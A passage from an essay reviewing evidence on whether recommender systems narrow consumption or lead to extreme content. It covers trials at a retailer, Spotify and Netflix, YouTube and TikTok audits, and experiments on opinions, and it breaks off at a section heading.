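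This is weaker support for Fleder and Hosanagar than it looks, because most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks. Lee and Hosanagar measured individual variety with a Gini coefficient that includes every subcategory, even those where the customer bought nothing. A customer who buys from only one of n subcategories therefore scores 1 − 1/n, whatever the recommender did. In the automotive department, the average score was 0.9706, or 33/34, in all three groups, so every buyer bought from a single subcategory and no effect could have shown up. The measure also treats any additional subcategory as more variety, so some of the widening in other departments may reflect larger baskets.

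The subcategories people bought together provide better evidence. Lee and Hosanagar linked two subcategories in a network if at least one customer bought from both. The five biggest subcategories had links to an average of 36 others in the control group and 52 with the purchase-based panel. So people were buying across departments more often, even as the same few subcategories gained share.

The film department is a small example of the pattern. With the purchase-based panel, comedy became the leading genre, with a market share 11 percentage points higher than that of action, the control group's leader. More customers also bought films from more than one genre, but they tended to explore in similar directions, much as Fleder and Hosanagar had predicted.

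### Personalized podcasts against popular ones

The podcast trial on Spotify had nearly the opposite result. It ran in seventeen countries from 18 April to 2 May 2019, among paying subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone in the analysis had a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For 405,401 of them, a neural network filled the shelf with personalized suggestions. The other 447,536 saw the podcasts most popular in their demographic group.

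Personalization raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%, from a low base. The share of users who played any podcast rose from about 4.8% to 6.5%. Holtz and colleagues estimate that the whole increase in streams came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts, and that people who would have listened with or without personalization streamed slightly less with it.

Among people who played at least one podcast, the average entropy of their listening across categories was 11.51% lower with the personalized shelf. That comparison is not fully randomized, since the personalized shelf may have attracted different listeners. Holtz and colleagues therefore used demographic data to estimate the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found an 11.29% reduction. Users also became less alike, with intragroup diversity rising by 5.96%, from 0.710 to 0.753.

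(If one includes the people who played nothing, average entropy *rose* by 21%. A non-listener scores zero, and the personalized shelf turned more of them into listeners. Anyone who wanted to report that personalization broadens people's horizons could have found a number for it.)

The narrowing is statistically solid, but it is based on very few plays. Dividing streams by listeners gives about 1.6 plays per person over two weeks in the control group and 1.5 in the personalized group. A person who plays one single-category podcast has an entropy of zero, however broad their interests. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall in entropy came from people playing shows with fewer category tags. The trial shows that personalized suggestions led newcomers to sample podcasts from fewer categories, but calling that a filter bubble would overstate the result.

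### Why the two trials disagree

| | Retailer | Spotify podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| What the control group saw | No recommendations | Podcasts popular in their demographic group |
| What the algorithm learned from | Views or purchases of the store's products | Music listening and demographics |
| Updates during the trial | Every three days | None |
| Main measure | Sales of products and subcategories | Podcast categories |
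| Concentration of total consumption | Rose | Fell |
| Variety of each user | Flat or slightly higher | Fell |

The choice of measure doesn't seem to explain why the two experiments differ on concentration. Holtz and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient for individual podcasts, which is close to what the retailer study measured. It fell from 0.692 to 0.642 across the top 1,000 podcasts. The Spotify results therefore point away from concentration at both levels, while the retailer's point towards it at both.

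The control conditions are a much better explanation. Spotify's control group saw lists of hits, and everyone in a demographic group saw the same list. Almost any personalized system would spread listening more widely than that. The retailer's control group saw no recommendation panel, so no panel steered its shoppers towards the same products. Both results would follow if personalized recommendations concentrate consumption more than no recommendations do, but less than a bestseller list does.

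Work on Netflix supports that ordering. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues fitted a model of viewing choices to data on two million American subscribers and about 7,000 titles, then used it to predict what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing. If ten titles split all viewing equally, the index is 0.1.

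| Replacement | Chance of watching anything that day | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorization, an older personalized method | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Netflix's recommender therefore greatly reduces concentration compared with a list of hits, and slightly increases it compared with random suggestions. These differences look small in the Gini coefficient because it reflects inequality across the whole catalogue, while the HHI squares each title's share and so gives the largest titles most of the weight.

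These are still predictions from a model, but Zielnicki and colleagues tested the model against real viewing more closely than is possible with the simulated feedback loops. Netflix ran a five-week experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so, in eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of where the displaced viewing would go correlated at 0.86 with where it actually went.

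The results depend on the algorithm as well as the comparison, as the matrix factorization row suggests. In *Economic corollaries of personalized recommendations*, a study from the Korean university KAIST, Molaie and Lee (2022) tested a neural collaborative filter and a deep content filter, which uses the products' own attributes, in a randomized field experiment on sales. Recommenders could raise or lower aggregate sales diversity, and Molaie and Lee conclude that the direction depends on the design. Individual diversity fell, as it did on Spotify. Lee and Hosanagar tested only collaborative filters, so their result may not apply to recommenders in general.

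In the experiments, recommendations tended to reduce the variety of what each person consumed, except at the retailer. I don't think the retailer's result deserves much weight, because so few of its customers bought more than one item.

### What happened when the recommendations stopped

During the Spotify trial, the personalized shelf also affected listening that began elsewhere in the app, such as in search or the user's own library. Podcast streams rose by 10.47% outside the home screen and by 55.75% on it. Average entropy among people who listened outside the home screen was 3.31% lower than in the control group, compared with 17.70% lower on the home screen. Holtz and colleagues read this spillover as a sign that recommendations could affect users' preferences. They also cite an earlier experiment on online news in which personalization narrowed reading even in unpersonalized parts of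 the site.

The spillover into unprompted podcast listening could also come from how Spotify displayed its recommendations. Spotify hid the shelf as soon as a user played or followed any podcast, so anyone who wanted another episode of a recommended show had to get to it some other way. Searching for the show by name would count as unprompted listening, even if the user had only learned that the show existed and their tastes hadn't changed. The spillover is therefore real evidence that recommendations influence later choices, but only weak evidence that they shift preferences.

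The effects faded quickly once the trial ended, and on average the treated users went back to listening much as the control group did. Holtz and colleagues followed the same users until 17 July 2019, in periods of about two weeks. The differences in how much people listened, how varied their listening was and how much they differed from each other all shrank, and some vanished. They shrank both on the home screen and elsewhere, so the spillover faded too. The shrinking gap in variety suggests that the shelf did not give people a lasting taste for a narrower range of podcasts.

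This evidence is valuable because the researchers kept tracking users after the treatment stopped, while the retailer study has no purchase data from after its two weeks. But Spotify, which took the shelf down after the trial, relaunched the personalized version for everyone in late May, including the former control group. From then on, the groups would have converged even if the treated users' new habits had been permanent, so only the first few weeks after the trial are a clean test. The effects were already shrinking quickly before the relaunch, so it probably can't account for the whole decline.

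The treatment was also tiny, just ten fixed suggestions that disappeared after the first play. It had little effect, but this is weak evidence about what happens to someone who scrolls through a personalized feed every day for years.

The fading still matters for Stuart Russell's argument, because steering users works only if the change in them lasts long enough to produce engagement later. On Spotify, the extra listening largely stopped when the recommendations did, so most of the 28.90% increase seems to have come from matching users' existing tastes rather than changing them.

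### Broad and narrow listeners

A company might have reasons of its own not to narrow its users. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied music, using a month of data from more than 100 million users. They gave each song a position in a 40-dimensional space, in which songs that often share a playlist lie close together. A user's score is

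GS = Σⱼ wⱼ cos(sⱼ, μ) / Σⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the number of times the user played song j, sⱼ is the song's position and μ is the average position of everything the user played. Specialists, who play similar songs, score close to 1, and generalists score lower. Entropy would give the same value to a person who alternates between two Beatles songs and a person who alternates between funk and Gregorian chant. This score tells them apart.

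For the vast majority of users, the music they chose themselves was more varied than the music Spotify chose for them. People whose listening broadened over a year also moved away from Spotify's selections. But people may turn to the algorithm when they want more of the same, so neither finding shows that it narrowed anyone's listening. The music counted as chosen by Spotify also includes charts and playlists made by human editors. The breadth of users' listening was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between their scores a year apart.

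Generalists were much more likely to stay. Among the least active subscribers, specialists left at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, and generalists 5 points above it. Among the most active users of the free version, extreme generalists were 35 points more likely than extreme specialists to start paying. Anderson and colleagues caution that the link may not be causal, because varied listening may simply be a sign that someone loves music. If even part of it is causal, Spotify would lose subscribers by using a recommender that narrowed what they listen to.

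Their one-week experiment on 540,000 free users suggests an incentive in the other direction. Spotify ordered the songs in playlists devoted to particular decades either by popularity or by closeness to the user's taste. Ordering by taste raised the number of songs streamed by 10% among generalists and by 26% among specialists. Personalization thus increases streaming more among people with narrow tastes, which is part of Russell's argument. The experiment didn't make anyone's tastes narrower, though, and a larger gain over a popularity ranking doesn't mean that specialists listened more in total. Maximizing next week's streams might favor specialists, while maximizing subscriptions might favor generalists.

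### Netflix in 2025

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports the largest trial in this section and the most informative recent one on a consumer platform. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Netflix at the time, analyzed 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. Netflix froze the recommender for the control group and gave everyone else in the trial each improvement as it came out. The engineers wanted the changes to raise engagement, and none of the changes targeted titles by popularity.

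The improvements moved viewing away from the biggest hits. The HHI of recommendations fell by 5.7% and that of plays by 1.2%. Nearly all the lost share went to moderately popular titles, between the 50th and 95th percentiles, and hardly any to the least popular half of the catalogue. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender recommends hits when it can't predict what else a person would like. Better algorithms need less data per title, so they resort to hits less often. Obscure titles still have too little data, or too few potential fans, for the improvement to matter.

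Engagement rose slightly at the same time: hours viewed by 0.37% and days with at least one play by 0.21%. The number of plays rose by 0.62%, but the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2%, which is at least a hint that individual viewing widened. (Different titles needn't be different kinds of title, and Netflix's researchers didn't report variety by genre.)

Fleder and Hosanagar's bias towards popular products therefore seems to be a weakness of algorithms with too little information, which engineers reduce as they try to increase engagement, rather than a permanent feature of recommenders. The Netflix result doesn't overturn the retailer result, because both Netflix groups had a sophisticated personalized recommender throughout. The Netflix experiment didn't test what people would watch with no recommendations at all, or whether two months of better suggestions changed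 viewers' tastes.

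## Audits of YouTube and TikTok: do recommendations lead to more extreme videos?

In the debate about YouTube, a "rabbit hole" is a chain of recommendations that leads someone from ordinary videos to increasingly extreme ones. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times in 2018 that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". YouTube attributes 70% of viewing time to its recommendations, so if Tufekci is right, the problem affects many people.

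YouTube's recommendations lead people to more extreme videos only if YouTube recommends videos more extreme than the ones they already watch, and they follow those recommendations to videos they wouldn't have watched anyway. The recommendations radicalize people only if their beliefs change too. Stuart Russell's argument that recommenders gain by making people more extreme depends on similar steps.

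### Comments and random walks

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues carried out the first large quantitative test in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019). They collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels and sorted the channels into mainstream media and three political communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" entertains white nationalist ideas but denies supporting white supremacy, and the "Alt-right" openly promotes ideas such as a white ethnostate.

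YouTube doesn't publish viewing histories, so Ribeiro and colleagues followed people through 72 million comments. Roughly 40% of the people commenting on Alt-right channels had earlier commented only on channels in the two milder communities. Former commenters on media channels never made up more than 6% of the Alt-right commenters. A manual check of 900 comments found only five that criticized the video, so a comment was usually a sign of approval.

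The 40% describes where Alt-right commenters came from. The chance that an Alt-lite viewer would move on to the Alt-right could be much lower. The most popular Alt-lite channel had 727 million views, compared with 62 million for the most popular Alt-right channel, so a small fraction of Alt-lite viewers could make up much of the Alt-right audience.

Comments also don't show how anyone found a video. To study the algorithm, the researchers collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who follows five of them at random. At the time, YouTube recommended whole channels as well as single videos. A simulated viewer who started from the Alt-lite came across an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time through channel recommendations and about 0.05% of the time through video recommendations. Even the 0.05% figure is probably too high, because the simulated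 viewer could not leave the set of channels in the study, while more than three-quarters of the real video recommendations led outside it.

Ribeiro and colleagues collected these recommendations without any viewing history, so the recommendations were not personalized. They avoided bold claims about the algorithm for that reason, and because YouTube might have promoted Alt-right videos more in earlier years. Their study is good evidence that people migrated to more extreme channels, but weak evidence about why they did.

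### A hundred thousand scripted viewers

In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) added personalization by running 100,000 "sock puppets", automated browsers that pose as users. Each one watched 30 seconds of each of 100 political videos from one of five bands running from left to right. The researchers then recorded its homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation for up to 20 steps.

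They estimated a video's slant from the Twitter users who shared it. If those users together followed C well-known conservative accounts and L well-known liberal ones, then

slant = (C − L) / (C + L)

which runs from −1 to +1. Videos below −0.6 counted as left and videos above +0.6 as right.

The homepages leaned towards each puppet's own side. The median slant of the recommended videos was −0.25 for puppets trained on left-wing videos, −0.04 for the centre and +0.29 for the right. Haroon and colleagues call this ideological bias, which is accurate relative to the centrist puppets. But the right-wing puppets had watched only videos with a slant of at least +0.6, so the median video YouTube recommended to them was much more moderate than anything they had watched.

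The up-next trails began from videos drawn equally from all five bands, so 20% of the starting videos were on the right. After 20 steps, that share had grown by a factor of 1.37 for right-wing puppets, to about 27%, and the share of left videos had grown by a factor of 1.32 for left-wing puppets. One would expect some such growth from any personalized system that starts from a random video and gradually returns to the user's apparent tastes.

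The evidence for escalation is that right-wing videos became more one-sided along the trail, with their average slant rising from 0.78 to 0.83. The average for left-wing videos went from −0.80 to −0.86. A slant of 0.78 means that 89% of the partisan accounts that shared a video were conservative, and 0.83 means 91.5%, so the change is small. "More radical" here describes who shared a video, not what it said. Puppets trained on the three middle bands showed no such drift.

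### What people watched

Researchers use panel studies, which record a sample of real people's browsing, to find out how many people have viewing histories like the sock puppets' and how those histories developed.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. People whose political viewing was mainly far-right made up about 0.05% of users. The far right's share of total watch time grew from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019.

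In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were slightly more common near the start. If recommendations were pulling people towards the extremes, these videos should become more common as a session goes on. Another YouTube video came immediately before 36% of far-right views, and the YouTube homepage before another 8%, so recommendations could have led directly to at most about 44% of them. Links from outside YouTube led to 41%. The far-right viewers were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites.

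The monthly figures are more useful for detecting slow changes over many months, which the session test would miss. They include a category of "anti-woke" channels, which oppose progressive social movements and overlap with Ribeiro's Intellectual Dark Web. A viewer in the anti-woke group had a 2% chance of being in the far-right group the following month, and a far-right viewer had a 6% chance of moving the other way. These rates fit with Ribeiro's finding, because 2% of a large group can make up a large share of a small one.

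One result does fit Russell's argument. The typical far-right or anti-woke viewer spent up to almost twice as long on political videos each month as viewers in the mainstream groups. If conversion to these views caused the extra viewing, a recommender that converted people might gain watch time. But people who already liked watching a lot of political video may instead be more likely to end up at the extremes.

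From July to December 2020, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, had 1,181 Americans use a browser extension that saved the videos they opened and the recommendations shown beside each video. Only 6.1% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. Heavy viewers of these channels tended to have scored high on hostile sexism in a survey two years earlier.

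Chen and colleagues also defined "rabbit hole" strictly, applying four conditions in sequence. Their "alternative" channels are roughly the anti-woke ones.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
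| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Their data also contain a version of Haroon's result. Beside an extremist video, 41% of recommendations led to another extremist video. Recommendations to alternative or extremist channels were very rare beside mainstream news and non-political videos, which together account for more than 96% of views. The audits and the panels don't contradict each other much, because the sock puppets had the viewing habits of a tiny minority, and YouTube does recommend that minority more of what it already watches.

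Chen and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound. People fail the last two conditions if recommendations had already led them to subscribe to an extremist channel, and the extension didn't cover phones. Even a small percentage of YouTube's audience is also a large number of people. Paul, in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, puts the number of regular American users at about 247 million, and 3% of that is more than seven million people in five months, though for many of them the rabbit hole may have been a single video.

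### The changes of 2019

YouTube changed between Tufekci's account and Chen's study. In 2019 the company announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, meaning those that come close to breaking its rules. It later said this had halved the watch time such videos got from recommendations, and reported a 70% fall in watch time from recommendations to people who weren't subscribers. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody had independently checked these figures against records of behaviour.

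If the figures are right, recommendations used to send much more traffic to borderline videos than they did by 2020. The recommendations Ribeiro collected also date from after the announcement, which might be why Alt-right videos hardly appeared in them. The 2016–2019 panel is the best evidence about the earlier period. It shows no drift within sessions, but it can't show what YouTube was recommending, and no outsider can rerun the old algorithm.

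### Four bots with the same past

Neither kind of study compares what a person watched with what the same person would have watched by following only the algorithm's recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. In early 2023, they replayed on YouTube sequences of 120 videos that members of a browsing panel had watched between October 2021 and December 2022.

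For each real person, whom they call a focal user, four bots with their own Google accounts watched the first 60 videos. At that point YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot went on to watch the person's remaining 60 videos, while the other three picked theirs by a rule:

- always the first video in the sidebar ("up next")
- a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar
- a random video from the top 15 on the homepage

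The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel. The average score is zero and the standard deviation 0.08, and they counted anything above 0.16 as far right. They then defined

preference = partisanship of the bot that copies the user − partisanship of the bot that follows the rule

A positive number means that the person watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have served up by itself.

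The researchers chose 125 focal users, 93 with far-right viewing histories and 32 centrists. They oversampled far-right histories because these made up only 1.12% of the histories in the panel. They ran the experiment two or three times for most users because YouTube's recommendations vary somewhat even for identical accounts.

On average, all three rules led to less partisan videos than the people had actually chosen. For centrists the four bots ended up in about the same place. The gap widened with the amount of far-right video in the person's history, and for the heaviest viewers it was large. Hosseinmardi and colleagues summarized the gaps with a regression that allows for how many centrist, right-wing and far-right videos the bots had watched in the first half:

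| Rule | Baseline gap in partisan score | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| First video in the sidebar | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random video from the sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random video from the homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 |

The baseline is the gap for a hypothetical viewer whose first 60 videos included none of those three kinds, so it isn't an average over real people. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the sidebar gaps by about 0.003, so 20 of them would add 0.06, or three-quarters of a standard deviation.

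The result held under several changes to the set-up. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found similar gaps with far-left viewers, and when the bots copying the 17 heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to their three most-visited channels. The second check matters because Chen had found that subscriptions were closely tied to extreme viewing.

They also looked at bursts, in which someone watches several far-right videos in quick succession. The 2021 panel had shown that people watch more far-right videos after a burst, and one explanation was that YouTube responds to the burst by recommending too many of them. With the bots, the gap between person and recommender grew as bursts got longer, because the people kept watching far-right videos and the recommender did not push the bots to watch as many.

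### How quickly the sidebar forgets

In a second experiment, each bot followed the viewing history of one of 44 far-right users, then switched to that of a randomly chosen centrist. Within about 30 videos, the partisanship of the sidebar recommendations was indistinguishable from a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30, but a few far-right videos still appeared there 60 videos later.

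A far-right watch history of 120 videos instead of 30 made no difference to how fast the sidebar recommendations changed, but it made the homepage recommendations change more slowly.

This bears on the difference between tailoring and steering. A system that had learned to keep people at the extremes, because they are profitable there, ought to resist when somebody leaves. The sidebar instead followed the bots to the centre at once, which is how a recommender behaves when it fits whatever its users seem to want now. (Thirty videos is still quite a lot of viewing for a person who has resolved to give something up.)

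### What the gap between the bots measures

The weakest step in the study is calling the gap "preference". Some of the person's 60 videos came from clicking on YouTube's recommendations, so the bot that copies the person doesn't show what that person would watch without an algorithm. The experiment compares someone who chooses from recommendations, searches and links with someone who lets the algorithm make every choice.

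Suppose a homepage shows 15 videos, of which 14 score zero and one is a far-right video scoring 0.30. A bot that picks at random will average 0.02. A person who always clicks on the far-right video will average 0.30, and the method will attribute the difference of 0.28 to their preference. This is only partly right, because YouTube put the video on the homepage, and some of these people would never have looked for it otherwise. The comparison therefore can't distinguish between a recommender that moderates what people watch and one that shows a few extreme videos to people who will click on them.

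Part of the moderation may also come from recommendations of non-political videos. Most of YouTube isn't political, and a cooking video presumably scores near zero, so this measure can't distinguish a bot that is shown non-political videos from one that is shown centrist news.

The rabbit hole claim is mainly about moderate people becoming extreme, but three-quarters of the focal users were already watching far-right videos. If YouTube drew one centrist in a hundred into extreme videos, the sample of 32 centrists would probably not include a single case. The histories explained only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gaps, so individual paths varied widely around the average.

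Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, the panel covered desktop computers but not phones, and all the data come from after 2019. The study also measured viewing, not opinions. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations changed human viewers' opinions.

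Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people who just let the next video play end up watching extreme videos. On YouTube in 2023, doing this usually led to less extreme videos.

### Real accounts, assigned clicks

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, reached a similar conclusion using people instead of bots. They had 1,639 American YouTube users log in to their own accounts in the autumn of 2020 and start from a video randomly assigned from a set of 24. Some users clicked on whichever recommendation interested them most, while others had to follow a fixed rule, such as always choosing the second recommendation.

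Republicans saw somewhat more conservative recommendations than other people when they could choose what to click on, but not when they followed fixed rules. The current video strongly predicted what YouTube recommended next, and viewing history beyond the last two videos mattered much less. That fits the bot experiment, in which the sidebar also responded mainly to recent videos.

Brown and colleagues found that the range of recommendations narrowed during the session, towards moderately conservative videos for Democrats and Republicans alike. They see this as evidence of "content rabbit holes" but not of a path to radicalization. The study covered a single session with volunteers who were not a representative sample. But because it used real people, it avoids the worry that YouTube treats automated accounts differently.

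### Three hundred thousand videos and the links between them

A more recent analysis of YouTube seems to point the other way. In *Social Identity Theory and Algorithmic Bias*, Carrasco-Farré, Grimaldi and colleagues (2025) built a network of more than 300,000 videos and the 1.7 million recommendation links between them. They compared this network with randomly rearranged versions of itself to identify unusual patterns. If links from centre-right to extreme right-wing videos are more common in the real network than in the rearranged ones, chance is not a good explanation for them.

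They found an excess of that kind but reported none for the centre-left. They also found that videos at each extreme had more links than expected to the opposite extreme. They call the attraction to extremes acrophily, and they conclude that the platform's design amplifies it rather than just reflecting what users like.

The network analysis and the bot study disagree partly because they use different benchmarks. Carrasco-Farré and colleagues compare recommendations with a random network, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compare them with a person's own choices. Suppose 2% of the links from centre-right videos would lead to the extreme right by chance, but 4% actually do. Carrasco-Farré and colleagues would report a doubling. A bot following those links at random would still end up elsewhere 96% of the time, and would look moderate compared with a person who seeks out extreme videos.

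The links show what YouTube places next to a video, but not whether users follow them. Chen's participants rarely followed such links without an existing interest, at least in 2020. Esade's *Why algorithms may be making political polarization worse than we think*, an article about the research from the business school where one of the team works, goes further than the link data supports when it describes the platform as steering users towards more extreme content.

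The finding about opposite extremes is harder to dismiss, because the bot study's main measure could easily miss it. Scores are negative for the left and positive for the right, so if YouTube showed a far-right viewer an equal mix of far-right and far-left videos, the average would be close to zero and would count as moderation. Such a mix could plausibly make people more hostile to their opponents without making their own views more extreme. The separate count of far-right videos in the bot study's forgetting experiment doesn't settle this either, because it leaves out far-left videos.

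Esade's article also argues that emotion plays a large role because angry and disgusted videos hold attention. *The Anatomy of Rabbit Holes* (Keijzer, Erhard and colleagues, 2026), another network study, offers some evidence against this. It found that the networks of conspiracy videos on YouTube were small and sparse, and that a video's number of views predicted how often YouTube recommended it, but its sentiment did not. The two results could both be right, since one concerns party politics and the other conspiracy videos.

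### YouTube Shorts

Most of this research concerns the traditional YouTube page, with its sidebar. On YouTube Shorts, viewers instead swipe through a feed of brief vertical videos. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts (2025)* followed chains of recommendations starting from videos about sensitive subjects, the South China Sea and Taiwan's election. The researchers classified 685,842 videos, according to Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025).

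The recommendation chains became less relevant to the starting subject after the first recommendation and shifted to entertainment. Watching each video for longer led to more sustained drift. In *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) compared still frames from successive videos and also found that chains starting from political subjects behaved differently from chains starting elsewhere.

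The researchers treat the drift as a bias against political content, which is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants people to hear about Taiwan's election. Their finding agrees with the bot study on the rabbit hole claim, since the recommendations lead away from politics rather than deeper into it. But the team had yet to compare politically engaged accounts with neutral ones. Results from Haroon's puppets and Chen's participants both suggest that a political history changes what YouTube recommends, so the drift away from politics may not occur for the people most at risk.

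### TikTok before the 2024 election

TikTok gives viewers even less choice. Its "For You" feed chooses the next video, and viewers influence it only indirectly, for instance by liking or sharing videos. This makes the distinction between a person's choices and the recommender's, which the bot study depends on, much less clear.

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with scripted accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia during the last 27 weeks of the campaign. The preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes the procedure. Each account watched up to 400 videos favourable to one party for a day, then watched whatever the feed recommended for six days, ten videos at a time with an hour's pause in between. Three language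 models labelled the political videos from their transcripts, and the study used the majority label.

Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side, most of it attacks on Democrats. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for likes, views and other measures of engagement.

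This imbalance between the parties doesn't show that the recommendations became more extreme. The researchers labelled videos by which party they supported or attacked, not by how extreme they were, and a feed could favour one party all year without escalating. The audit also had no bot that copied a real person's behaviour. A real Democrat might swipe past the attacks and soon see fewer of them.

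The cause of the skew is uncertain too. If TikTok had more Republican than Democratic videos to choose from, an algorithm with no political lean could produce the same pattern. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* acknowledges that the supply of partisan videos was uneven and that some of the imbalance carried over into the experiment. Adjusting for each video's popularity doesn't remove that imbalance.

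Audits also conflict on whether recommenders lean left or right. Yasir Zaki, one of the TikTok researchers, told PsyPost (*TikTok's algorithm exhibited pro-Republican bias during 2024 presidential race, study finds*) that his team's earlier audit of YouTube had found a left-leaning bias in the United States, but Brown's participants drifted to the right on the same platform. The studies used different methods and starting videos, and either difference could reverse the direction of the bias they found.

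Another drawback of American data is that a single left-right scale makes it hard to tell whether a recommender favours one side or whatever is far from the mainstream. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), a study of YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign, was designed to avoid this problem. France has several parties spread over five positions from far left to far right, so an audit there can distinguish between the two.

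## Experiments on what YouTube recommendations do to opinions

Audits and browsing panels cannot show whether videos change anyone's mind. Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube on which they controlled the recommendations. They used it to test whether recommendations change what people watch, and whether that viewing changes what they think.

### A copy of YouTube

Participants began with an assigned video about gun control or the minimum wage. They then chose each subsequent video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. They could like, dislike or save a video, and could skip to the end after 30 seconds. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Participants answered questions about the issue roughly a week before the session and again immediately after it.

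Liu, Baum and colleagues built a network of about 78,000 videos by starting from one Fox News video and one from The Atlantic and following YouTube's recommendations, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023). For gun control, they kept short videos that took a clear side, using a classifier that was right 82% of the time. They then checked many of the labels by hand, including those of all the opening videos but only 30% of the videos offered at the last choice. For the minimum wage, people labelled every video.

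The researchers created a filter bubble by changing the mix of recommendations. In the balanced feed, two of the four recommended videos took the same side as the one the participant had just watched, and two took the opposite side. In the slanted feed, three took the same side and one took the opposite side. The researchers divided participants into liberal, moderate and conservative thirds by their earlier answers on the issue. Liberals started with a liberal video, conservatives with a conservative one, and moderates with one or the other at random.

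When the researchers scored the transcripts for extremity, they found that YouTube's real recommendations led from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones. To test the effects of a rabbit hole, they therefore ran a separate experiment with their own sequences of minimum-wage videos, which either stayed equally extreme or became more so. Participants watched an assigned sequence and could not choose videos.

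| Experiment | Started | Recruited | Source of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control, slanted or balanced feed | June 2021 | 2,583 | Mechanical Turk |
| Minimum wage, slanted or balanced feed | April 2022 | 2,442 | Mechanical Turk |
| Minimum wage, slanted or balanced feed | April 2022 | 2,826 | YouGov |
| Minimum wage, constant or rising extremity | May 2024 | 1,032 | Mechanical Turk |

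Mechanical Turk is Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and YouGov is a polling company. The total of 8,883 includes everyone recruited. The three feed experiments had 6,044 people, down from 7,851, after the researchers removed repeat participants and people who never engaged with the site.

The data include more than 130,000 recommendations and 31,000 decisions to watch, like, dislike or save a video. The researchers used these to calculate measures such as the liberal share of each person's chosen videos, which they compared between the randomly assigned feeds. They compared opinions in the same way, adjusting for each person's earlier answers. They also corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, since a few of many comparisons will look significant by chance.

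### From recommendations to viewing

On average across the three feed experiments, the slanted feed raised the liberal share of the videos liberals chose to watch by 6 percentage points and lowered that share by 12 points for conservatives.

People who clicked at random would have shifted by about 12 points. That is less than one might expect from a feed in which 75% of the videos are on one side, and the reason is that the slant follows the last video watched. Somebody who picks the one dissenting video gets three more from that side. For a random clicker, the chance that choice number k is on the same side as the opening video is

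½ + ½ × (½)ᵏ

or 75%, 62.5%, 56% and 53% for the four choices. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% in the balanced feed.

Participants mildly preferred videos from their own side. In all four groups of liberals and conservatives, the share of own-side videos they chose was 4 to 5 percentage points higher than random choice would give. Some may not have been able to tell which side a video was on. In a separate test, people guessed a video's slant from the recommendation page better than chance, but had particular trouble with liberal videos about guns.

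The slanted feed's effect on watch time depended on the viewer and the starting video. It added 7.3 minutes among moderates in the YouGov experiment who started with a liberal video, but cut 4.9 minutes among moderates in the gun-control experiment who started with a conservative one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the "moderate" third still leaned liberal, so three more conservative videos put them off. If so, the slanted feed held people longer when it suited their existing views, which is a tailoring gain.

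### From viewing to opinions

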